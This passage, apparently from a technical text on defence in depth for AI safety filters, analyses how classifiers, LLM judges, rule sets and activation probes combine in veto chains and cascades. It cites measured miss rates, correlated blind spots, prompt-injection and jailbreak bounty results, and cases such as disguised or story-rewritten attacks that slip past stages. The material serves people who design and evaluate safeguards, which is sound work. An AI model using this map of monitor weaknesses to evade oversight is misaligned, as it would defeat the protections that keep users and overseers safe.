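In their example, a stage does little to stop an attack that isn't in the text it checks. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves. With the model alone, 80% of these attacks succeed. Adding the input classifier lowers that only to 76%, because it reads only the user's message. Adding the output filter then brings it to 42%, and also having a separate model without any permissions read the untrusted documents reduces it to 4.2%. Requests that retrieve documents the user has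 no right to see all get past the model and both filters. Only access control on the documents themselves stops them, and 2% still get through.

A stage that can't detect a certain kind of harm has a miss rate of 100% for it. The product rule then multiplies the chain's miss rate for that harm by 1, so the stage doesn't reduce misses but still adds false blocks.

It also means that a designer should apply the product rule to one kind of attack at a time. Suppose half of the textbook's attacks are direct injections and half are indirect. On average, the model lets through 60% of attacks, the input classifier 62.5% and the output filter about 53%. Multiplying these rates gives roughly 20%, but 6% of the direct attacks and 42% of the indirect ones succeed, so the true average is 24%. The product of the averages is too low, even though the stages are independent within each type, because attacks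 that are hard for one stage to catch tend to be hard for the others.

Darapaneni and colleagues give three reasons why real stages may not be independent:

- A judge from the same model family as the protected model can fall for the same input.
- Filters trained mostly on English can share a blind spot. If the input classifier can't parse Telugu written in Latin script, the output classifier probably can't either.
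- In the design with a separate reading model, an attacker who gets a message through to the model that does have permissions defeats several protections at once.

They still recommend the calculation as a starting point, since it shows which attacks only one control can stop and which none can. That seems right, because a designer doesn't have to assume independence to see that only one stage can detect a given attack.

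### What the bounds assume

The bounds hold without independence, but only if every stage judges the same content and none drops out. If the judge in the example times out and the veto chain continues without it, the miss rate rises from 0.8% to 8%, and the guaranteed maximum rises from 10% to 20%. Stopping early after a final decision doesn't affect these figures, because later verdicts couldn't have changed the outcome.

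The rates used in the bounds also have to describe the same set of responses. A developer who measures the guard model in its place behind the judge gets its miss rate on only the harmful responses the judge let through. That rate belongs in the exact version of the product rule, but the bounds need the guard model's miss rate on all harmful responses.

False-block rates can vary a lot with the kind of traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of one probe so that it blocked 1% of a collection of general instructions. When they tested 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, 26 went unanswered with the probe, compared with 8 with no safeguard.

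In the same experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each of their seven safeguards separately on the 100 harmless prompts. They counted a false refusal whenever a prompt got no answer, even if the model itself had refused. The worst safeguard caused 39 refusals. If refusals had been independent across safeguards, about 81 prompts would have been refused at least once, but only 60 were, because many refusals fell on the same prompts. Part of this overlap comes from the counting method, since the model's own 8 refusals counted even against filters that had blocked nothing.

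The assembled chain refused 83 prompts, those 60 plus 23 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. If all seven stages had judged the same content, the chain would have refused only the 60. But two of them change how the model produces the content instead of judging it. One adds a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the other replaces the prompt with several scrambled copies and takes a majority vote over the answers. Together they led the model to refuse prompts that it had answered with either one alone.

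## Whether different stages miss the same responses

The judge, guard model and keyword filter in the earlier example together miss 0.8% of harmful responses if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if they all miss the same ones. If the correlation ρ between two stages' misses is known, the formula in the previous section gives their joint miss rate.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of research on redundant programs, derives an equivalent formula for two programs whose behaviour on every input is known. The formula holds for any pair of stages, but to use it a designer has to measure ρ or have some reason to expect a particular value.

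The same ρ can also mean different things for different pairs. If *m*₁ is the smaller miss rate and *m*₂ the larger, ρ can't exceed √( *m*₁(1 − *m*₂) / (*m*₂(1 − *m*₁)) ). At this maximum, the second stage catches nothing new. The maximum was about 0.67 for the judge and the guard model but is only 0.41 for the judge and the keyword filter, so a correlation of 0.4 would make this filter almost useless behind this judge.

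### Why separately built stages fail together

By the 1980s, some engineers were trying to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. They hoped teams that didn't communicate would make unrelated mistakes. In a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee proved that writing programs separately isn't enough to make their failures independent.

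Their model gives every input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the share of all the programs people might have written for the task that would fail on *x*. For a filter chain, θ(*x*) would be the probability that a stage picked at random from some family of similar stages misses the harmful response *x*. If a developer picks two stages separately, the probability that both miss *x* is θ(*x*)². The average over all harmful responses is

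joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every response is equally difficult. Otherwise, two stages from the same family will on average miss more responses together than the product rule predicts, even if their developers had no contact.

Suppose half of the harmful responses are blunt and half are disguised, and each stage misses 2% of the blunt ones and 38% of the disguised ones, or 20% overall. By the product rule, two such stages would jointly miss 4%. But if the stages err independently only within each half, they jointly miss 0.04% of the blunt responses and 14.44% of the disguised ones, or 7.24% overall. The extra 3.24 percentage points are the variance of the difficulty, measured here by the miss rate, since each half's rate is 18 points from the 20% average and 0.18² = 0.0324.

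The first stage changes the mix of responses that reach the second. About 95% of the responses that get past the first stage are disguised, so the second stage misses 36% of what reaches it instead of its usual 20%. A third stage of the same kind would bring the joint miss rate down to 2.7%, compared with 0.8% if the stages' misses were independent. After that, almost all the remaining responses are disguised, and each further stage misses about 38% of those it receives.

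The error can be much larger when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered hypothetical programs that fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. About 99% of the inputs cause no failures, but a few make up to 10% of the programs fail. A majority vote among five programs would reduce the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude if failures were independent, but reduces it by only about two in their model. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent this distribution because nobody had measured a real one, but it shows that a low joint failure rate is not evidence of independence.

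The theorem describes an average over all the pairs a developer could have picked. A particular pair may share fewer failures, and two programs can even fail on entirely different inputs. So the theorem is a reason to expect similar stages to miss some of the same responses, but it doesn't replace measuring the two stages a company uses.

### Designs with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, because an input that causes trouble for one may be easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative:

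joint miss rate = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

In the example with blunt and disguised responses, the first stage could have any of these second stages behind it. Each misses 20% overall.

| Second stage | Misses among blunt responses | Misses among disguised responses | Joint miss rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as the first | 2% | 38% | 7.24% |
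| No particular weakness | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Opposite weakness | 38% | 2% | 0.76% |

Programs with opposite weaknesses fail together far less often than independent ones, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming opposite weaknesses in a real project and thought the case might be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They expected the weaknesses of most pairs of different designs to overlap somewhat, though less than those of two copies of one design. Littlewood and Miller also proved that spreading designs evenly is best when a system needs only one working program, as a veto chain does to catch a harmful response. With three equally good designs and five places, for example, using the designs two, two and one times is better than using them three, one and one times.

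The condition that the two stages be equally good matters. A second stage that missed 95% of blunt responses and 35% of disguised ones would still have the opposite weakness to the first, but the pair would miss 7.6%, more than two stages of the original kind. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that two designs that are each worse than the best available can make a better pair if they differ enough. To choose well, a developer would need to know how often each design fails on each kind of input, which developers seldom know in advance.

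### Twenty-seven programs and 32 antivirus engines

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, who wrote 27 programs without discussing the task among themselves. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed the required 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more in 1984 and compared their output with that of a reference program.

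The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities, so attending the same university doesn't fully explain why students made the same mistakes.

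Some of these faults were ordinary human oversights. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can compute the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the second case. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 tests because of this, and another failed on 37. The first program also failed on all 37 of those tests, so it was no help as a backup there. The same mistake doesn't always produce that much overlap. Four students wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, and each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result. The mistake made more than one of these programs fail on only eight tests.

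Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one problem, with fairly short programs, and did not conclude that redundancy was useless. They later calculated the reliability of every trio of their programs under majority voting. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as the single programs, although some trios were worse than some single programs. The experiment showed that the programs did not fail independently, but that redundancy usually helped.

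Antivirus software is a closer comparison for a filter chain, because each engine returns a verdict on the same file and a computer can block the file if any engine flags it. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues) explored how much detection improves when several engines check each file. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) describes the data as 1,599 malware samples that a network of honeypots, or decoy computers, collected over 178 days. The researchers submitted the samples to 32 engines through VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on the same file.

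No single engine detected every sample, but almost 25% of the possible pairs and more than half of the possible trios did. Some makers also took longer than others to add signatures for malware their engines had missed, so a second engine could shorten how long a computer was exposed.

These are good results for combining detectors, but about three quarters of the pairs still missed at least one sample. The samples were all malware, so they can't show how many harmless files a second engine would block. They also came only from the malware in circulation at that time. There is little other evidence of this kind. Industry standards commonly call for diverse barriers, but Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues found in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that measurements of how well such barriers work were rare.

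### Rules and judges on the same agent actions

Yang, whose study of agent actions showed how much the counting of "review" verdicts can matter, also measured which actions the stages missed together. The 1,119 actions came from three collections, all from the project that had developed the rules:

- 300 that the developers had used to tune the rules.
- 630 that they wrote later, adding a rule whenever an action exposed a gap.
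- 189 from areas that the rules had not been written for, such as cloud accounts and databases.

The four judges were GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. They saw each action but not its written description, because the descriptions often revealed the answer. Nobody revised the actions to get past the stages, so the results do not cover an adaptive attacker.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions that should have been blocked (10.5%). If their misses were independent, they would have had about six in common (1.1% of the 560), but they had 29 (5.2%). The rules missed more actions than either judge, but they missed only seven of the 59 that Opus missed (1.3% of the 560). The rules would therefore catch 52 of Opus's misses, while Haiku would catch 30. These figures count "review" as a catch.

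Yang summarises the overlap in a chain as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning how many independent stages would produce the same joint miss rate:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the stages' individual miss rates, which for two stages is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 10.5% and the joint miss rate is 5.2%, so *n* is 1.32, compared with 2 for two independent stages.

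The score is lowest when the other stages miss everything that the best stage misses. This floor is 1 if all the stages have the same miss rate and higher otherwise. For the judge and keyword filter in the earlier example, with miss rates of 10% and 40%, *g* is 20% and the floor is 1.43. A score of 1.43 could be mistaken for some benefit from the second stage, even though the filter would catch nothing that the judge misses. Yang therefore reports the floor beside each score.

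This table gives some of Yang's results when "review" counts as a miss:

| Stages | Harmful actions all of them missed, out of 560 | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
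| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

All four judges together missed 19 actions, while Opus and the rules missed seven. The last score is imprecise because it depends on two actions (95% interval 2.14 to 3.81).

The difference between the two kinds of pair was more stable than the miss rates of individual judges. Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed model versions, because the service had sometimes substituted another version of Opus. With "review" counted as a catch, Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, mostly because the second run used an earlier version of the model. But by the stricter count, pairs of judges still scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and the rules paired with one judge scored between 1.88 and 2.18.

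Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model scored between 1.34 and 1.44, slightly above the 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. Yang doesn't attribute this to the change of company, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model version or settings. Yang then added a DeepSeek model, with complete records, on 431 of the harmful actions. Its pairs with the four other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, and its pair with the rules scored 1.83. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026), an overview of how AI agents fail when they work with databases, also cites research showing that models from different providers make correlated errors. Zhang recommends checks that don't depend on a model wherever a program can do the checking.

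### How much a stage adds behind others

A stage's own miss rate was a poor guide to its value in the chain. For each of the four possible trios of judges, Yang counted how many of the trio's misses another stage would catch. The rules caught between 17 and 28, with "review" counted as a miss. The fourth judge caught between 0 and 13, although the judges' average miss rate was about the same as that of the rules.

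Yang then added a set of rules written for cloud services. The rules' own miss rate fell by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the whole chain's miss rate didn't change, because the rules caught exactly the same actions as before among those each trio of judges missed. Nearly all the new catches were in the 189 unfamiliar actions, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

The extension also made the overlap look worse. On the unfamiliar actions, the score for the rules with GPT-5.5 fell from 1.96 to 1.71, even though both still missed the same seven actions. The rules now caught some actions that GPT-5.5 had already caught, so the seven joint misses made up a larger share of the rules' remaining misses. A falling score therefore doesn't always mean that a chain has become less safe, so it helps to look at the joint misses directly.

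A stage can also err independently and still be of little use. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of the first two collections, where the developers had tuned or patched them, but 46 of 87, or 52.9%, in the unfamiliar one. A stage that misses half of all harmful actions, and errs independently, also misses about half of those the other stage misses. Yang tested an even weaker stage, a list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. It caught at most three of the actions missed by any trio of judges.

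### What Yang could not establish

The near-zero correlation between the rules and the judges doesn't prove that they are independent. Yang tested for independence using the odds ratio, which compares the odds that the rules miss an action when the judge misses it with the odds when the judge catches it. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang required the data to rule out any ratio below one half or above two. No pair passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is compatible with anything from a helpful negative association to a strong overlap. Three of the four pairs had so little data that they couldn't have passed even with a ratio of exactly 1.

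All four pairs passed a second test, which required an absolute correlation below 0.30. But GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed when "review" counted as a catch, even though those two clearly overlapped, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had planned this comparison in advance to check the test, and discarded the test when the judges passed.

Yang also estimated how much of the overlap between judges comes from varying difficulty, the mechanism Eckhardt and Lee described. For each pair of judges, Yang rated an action's difficulty by how many of the other stages missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which stages Yang used for the rating and how "review" counted. The rest might come from a blind spot the judges share or from difficulty the rating didn't capture. Pairs of judges jointly missed disguised commands, one candidate for a shared blind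 spot, less often than other harmful actions.

The advantage of the rules was smaller on data from another team. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude models on risky commands from RedCode, a public test set, and analysed the 558 that all three models had judged. Every stage missed most of them. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 means the two stages miss commands independently, the rules paired with one judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19.

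Results for agent actions may not carry over to chat responses. A rule can match a command that deletes a database because the command has to follow a syntax that the computer can execute, but a chatbot can explain how to make a poison in many ways. Rules for responses would therefore probably have higher miss rates, and their misses might overlap with a judge's to a different degree. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards showed positive correlations under an adaptive attacker, which is some evidence of overlap in chat. An attacker who knew the rules could also write an action that none of them matches, so Yang warns against relying on a score near 2 as protection against someone looking for actions that every stage misses.

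### Shared failure modes and what correlated layers are worth

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same problem for AI safety as a whole. Many researchers now favour defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection, because they don't expect any single method to be reliable enough. Dung and Mai argue that this works only to the extent that the methods fail under different conditions. If ten methods each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, the same as with one method.

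Dung and Mai compared seven approaches to alignment against seven general ways they could fail. The approaches included training on human feedback and having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. One failure mode is that developers are unwilling to accept the drawbacks of a safe system, such as lower performance. Another is a sudden jump in capabilities that takes a system beyond the level at which a method works. They tentatively concluded that the approaches share many failure modes but also differ notably. If the approaches do share many failure modes, the risk is higher than one would expect from the number of available methods, and developers have reason to be more cautious.

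This analysis was theoretical, without measured failure rates, and mostly concerned how developers design and train models. It left out monitoring, which Dung and Mai considered promising for defence in depth because it differs from the approaches they examined. Still, the first failure mode could easily affect a whole filter chain. If a company decides that its checks make the chatbot too slow or block too many harmless responses, it may weaken or remove several stages at once, even if those stages miss different responses.

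Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and layers don't have to be independent to be useful. Littlewood and colleagues note that if a system has two copies of one program and either can trigger a shutdown, replacing one copy with a different program can't make the system less reliable at shutting down. For a veto chain, this means a second stage reduces misses whenever it catches anything the first one missed. Haiku and Opus overlapped heavily, but Haiku still caught about half of what Opus missed. If each of Dung and Mai's ten methods after the first stopped half of the remaining failures, the probability that all ten fail would be about one in 5,000. That is much higher than one in ten billion, but about 500 times lower than the probability that a single method fails.

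Each new layer probably won't keep removing half of the failures, because those that remain tend to be the hard ones. Haiku and Opus together missed 35 of Yang's actions by the stricter count. Adding Sonnet caught only three of them, and then adding GPT-5.5 caught 13 of the remaining 32. Sonnet might still have been worth including, since it raised false alarms on only 4 of the 379 harmless actions, but with a higher false-alarm rate it could easily have done more harm than good.

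Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails in the same situations as existing methods. For example, the rules in Yang's study missed more actions than Opus but worked better alongside it than any other judge did. The list of 50 patterns shows the limit of this advice, since it worked quite differently from the judges but caught too little to help much. Littlewood and colleagues add that the alternative to writing a second program is often to improve the first. A company with a fixed budget would therefore have to compare the misses that a new stage would catch with those it could eliminate by spending the same money on its existing stages.

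## Cheap first stages that decide what later stages see

A veto chain has to run every stage on every response it releases. Since nearly all responses are harmless, a company that adds an expensive judge pays for it on nearly all its traffic. A cascade avoids most of that cost. A cheap first stage checks every response, releases the ones that look harmless, and escalates the rest to a more expensive second stage, which decides whether to block them.

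A cascade is a kind of early-release chain because it releases a response if either stage accepts it. The first stage can make the final decision to release a response, but not to block one.

### Expected cost and misses

Suppose the first stage costs *c*₁ per response and the second costs *c*₂, and the first stage escalates a share *q* of all responses. Then

expected cost per response = *c*₁ + *q* · *c*₂

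Mayoral-Vilches (2026) points out in *CTO*, a paper on a small cybersecurity model, that the cascade costs less than running the second stage on everything if *q*, the fraction of responses escalated, is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs per response of the first and second stages. If the first stage costs a tenth as much as the second, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of responses.

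A harmful response can get out in two ways. Either the first stage releases it, or the first stage escalates it and the second stage misses it:

miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂

Here *m*₂ is the share of *escalated* harmful responses that the second stage misses. If a developer measures it that way, the formula is exact whether or not the stages err independently. Even a perfect second stage can't bring the miss rate below *m*₁. The false-block rate is *f*₁ · *f*₂, where *f*₁ is the share of harmless responses that the first stage escalates and *f*₂ is the share of those that the second stage blocks.

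A low threshold on the first stage keeps *m*₁ small. Suppose a judge costs 20 times as much as the small classifier in front of it and misses 10% of the harmful responses it receives. With invented error rates for the classifier, three thresholds give these results:

| Classifier's threshold | Harmful responses it releases | Harmless responses it escalates | Misses by the cascade | Cost, compared with the judge on everything |
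|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 1% | 37% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 5% | 17.2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 20% | 10.9% | 25% |

The classifier's threshold can be as low as 0.1 in a cascade because the judge reviews flagged responses before any are blocked. At that threshold, the classifier flags a fifth of all harmless responses, which would be too many to refuse if it made the final decision. The cascade misses only slightly more harmful responses than the judge would alone, and it costs a quarter as much to run.

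Overlapping misses are a problem in a veto chain but not in a cascade. If the judge would also have missed every harmful response the classifier releases, putting the classifier first adds no misses. A developer choosing a first stage that uses little compute should therefore worry mainly about the harmful responses it releases that the judge would have caught.

### Face detection in 2001

The standard example of a cascade comes from computer vision. To find faces in a photograph, a program examines small windows of the image at every position and scale. A typical image has about 50,000 windows, and at most a few dozen contain a face. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a detector that discards most windows after very little computation. In output filtering, a discarded window corresponds to a released response, and a face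 corresponds to a harmful response.

The first stage of Viola and Jones's face detector makes two brightness comparisons in each image window. One checks whether the area around the eyes is darker than the upper cheeks, and the other checks whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose. Together they take about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones lowered the threshold until this stage detected every face in a validation set. At that threshold, it also passed 40% of the windows without a face and rejected the other 60%, which needed no further processing. The full detector had 38 stages and more than 6,000 features, but on a test set of 75 million windows it computed an average of only 10 features per window.

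In a companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones call such a first stage a "pre-filter". The program can discard a window labeled "non-face" at once, but a window labeled "face" needs further checking. They argue that each stage should aim for a very high detection rate, even if it makes many false alarms. By their arithmetic, for 38 stages to find 90% of faces, each can lose an average of only 0.28% of the faces that reach it. If each lost 1%, the detector would find only 68%.

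Viola and Jones trained each later stage on the windows that had passed all the earlier ones. Those windows are harder to classify, so at the same detection rate a later stage passes a larger share of the windows without a face. For the same reason, a judge's error rates on ordinary responses are a poor estimate of its error rates on escalated ones.

Viola and Jones credit Rowley and colleagues with an earlier face detector in which a fast, less accurate neural network picked out regions for a slower one to check. Face detection is an easier setting than safety filtering, because nobody was altering the faces to get them past the first stage.

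### Anthropic's first cascade

Cunningham and colleagues adopted a cascade because their best classifier, which read each response together with its prompt, cost 50% more to run than Anthropic's previous system. Both stages were language models fine-tuned as classifiers. The first was an internal model about a third of the size and cost of the second, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic to the second.

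By the formula, this should take 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The overall saving fits less well. They report that the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier classifier, and that the newer second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold reduction. That leaves a 1.8-fold reduction from using two stages, compared with the 2.3 the formula predicts. The published inputs are approximate, and the formula leaves out any overhead from running two models.

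Even if the first stage had escalated nothing, the cascade would still have used a third as much compute as running the second stage on every output. Saving much more would have required a first stage that used less compute.

To test the cascade, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work across most harmful questions in a field. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

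| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |

The cascade seems to have matched the single classifier with a fraction of the compute, but the counts are small. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascade, so the comparison with the other two systems is rough.

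No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### A probe as the first stage

The production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaces the small first-stage model with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma models to illustrate the difference in computation. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

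The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier

Each *z* is a score that the function σ turns into a probability, so 0 means 50% and a negative score means the exchange is probably harmless.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored the traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a second look, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

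Since the probe uses almost no compute, the compute formula reduces to *q* · *c*₂, or 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first cascade's figure was 43%, so by this formula the new one should use about one-eighth as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold reduction.

The refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% of Anthropic's earlier published system but slightly above the 0.036% that Cunningham and colleagues list for the first cascade. The clearest improvement over that cascade is therefore the reduction in compute.

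The evidence that the production version is also harder to break is weaker. In about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. They found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate of the four systems. But if the production version were as vulnerable as the first cascade, attackers would have a 48% chance of finding no more than one vulnerability in that many attempts. At the previous generation's rate, the chance would be about 12%. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but attackers often send many variations of one idea, so the evidence is probably even weaker than these figures suggest.

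### Why the probe and the classifier complement each other

In a plain cascade, the second stage alone determines what happens to an escalated response. The production version combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 (a 95% probability of harm) and the classifier gives it −1 (27%). The combined score is 1.2 (77%). If the system blocks anything above 0, it blocks this exchange, which the classifier alone would have released.

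Combining scores helps most when the probe and the classifier tend to misjudge different exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks by people whose attempts they hadn't used for training. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the first cascade's two text classifiers did about which exchanges were most suspicious. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly.

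The probe was trained on the same exchanges as the text classifiers, so different training data doesn't explain the result. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe appears to use different signals. One possible reason is that a separate classifier can misclassify a disguised request, but the protected model has to interpret the request to answer it, and its activations may reflect that interpretation.

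The weights for each pair were chosen on the same exchanges used for testing, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. But when the probe was combined with the Haiku classifier, equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. That would be a serious drawback if every flag led to a refusal, but the classifier can outweigh the probe's false alarms. It cannot correct the probe's misses, because the system combines the scores only for exchanges the probe escalates.

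### First stages that can also block

Google's cascade for Gemini starts with a probe that can make the final decision that a prompt is harmless or harmful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above an upper one. It sends the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that acts as a judge.

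The best cascade deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. With a nearly free probe, such a cascade could defer only about 2% of prompts, assuming the deferred prompts are of average length.

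Deferring more prompts to Flash than the optimum made the results worse. If the probe is already confident and right, sending the prompt to Flash can't improve the answer and may make it wrong. Flash is the more expensive stage, but it isn't better at everything. On harmful prompts altered with known jailbreak techniques, Flash missed 8.7% and the probe missed 2.4%. On attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, Flash missed 20.7% and the probe missed 42.5%.

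The error bars on these comparisons are wide, and most overlap. The study covers only prompts, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their findings nevertheless informed the probes that Google now uses against cyber misuse in Gemini.

A cascade can also do worse than its second stage on both kinds of error, as in one of the tests in *CTO*. The model comes from Alias Robotics, the company where Mayoral-Vilches works. It can score a yes-or-no question in a few milliseconds without writing any text, or it can write out an answer more slowly. The cascade uses the slow mode only when the fast mode is unsure. On requests from WildJailbreak, a public test set, the results were:

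| | Harmful requests caught, out of 300 | Harmless requests flagged, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | 264 | 13 |
| Slow mode | 289 | 30 |
| Cascade | 279 | 32 |

The cascade used the slow mode for 129 of the 510 requests, or about a quarter. However, it caught ten fewer harmful requests than the slow mode alone and flagged two more harmless ones. An odd choice of thresholds may explain some of the false alarms. The cascade sent requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to the slow mode, but outside that range it treated every score above 0.2 as harmful. It would therefore flag a request that scored 0.25 without checking it again, even though it would recheck a more suspicious one that scored 0.35.

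In Mayoral-Vilches's tests, the cascade beat both modes when they were about equally good and made different mistakes. In a review of code for security flaws, the fast mode scored 84.1%, the slow mode 88.8% and the cascade 90.2%. When one mode was much better, adding the other usually made the results worse. The fast mode was 96.5% accurate at recognising refusals, but the cascade was only 82.3% accurate because it sent uncertain cases to the slow mode, which was poor at recognising them. These are a developer's tests of its own small model, but the explanation is general. Escalation improves decisions only if the second stage is better on the cases it receives, which a more expensive stage may not be.

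### Sorting by topic first

A first stage can screen for topic rather than harm. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes a monitor whose first tier is a fast classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology. If it is, a check that uses more compute then examines it. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6, in which a topical classifier flags content about biology or cybersecurity and a model trained to reason about safety then assesses it.

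In *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI warns that its open model, which classifies content by reasoning from a written policy, can need a lot of time and computation. The company adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. Using such a model as a second stage is practical only if few responses reach it.

Recognising a topic is usually easier than judging whether a response is dangerous. A biology student's homework and instructions for growing a pathogen both count as biology, so the first stage can escalate both without telling them apart. But this means *q* can't be much lower than the share of traffic about the topic, however harmless that traffic is. The first stage also releases any harmful response it doesn't recognise as biology, such as one the model has written as a cooking recipe. Anthropic's first stages look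 for jailbreak attempts instead, which lets them release ordinary biology questions but requires a harder judgement.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that work more like Anthropic's probe. According to NeuralTrust, when one of these classifiers detects a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm at the first stage therefore delays the answer instead of blocking it.

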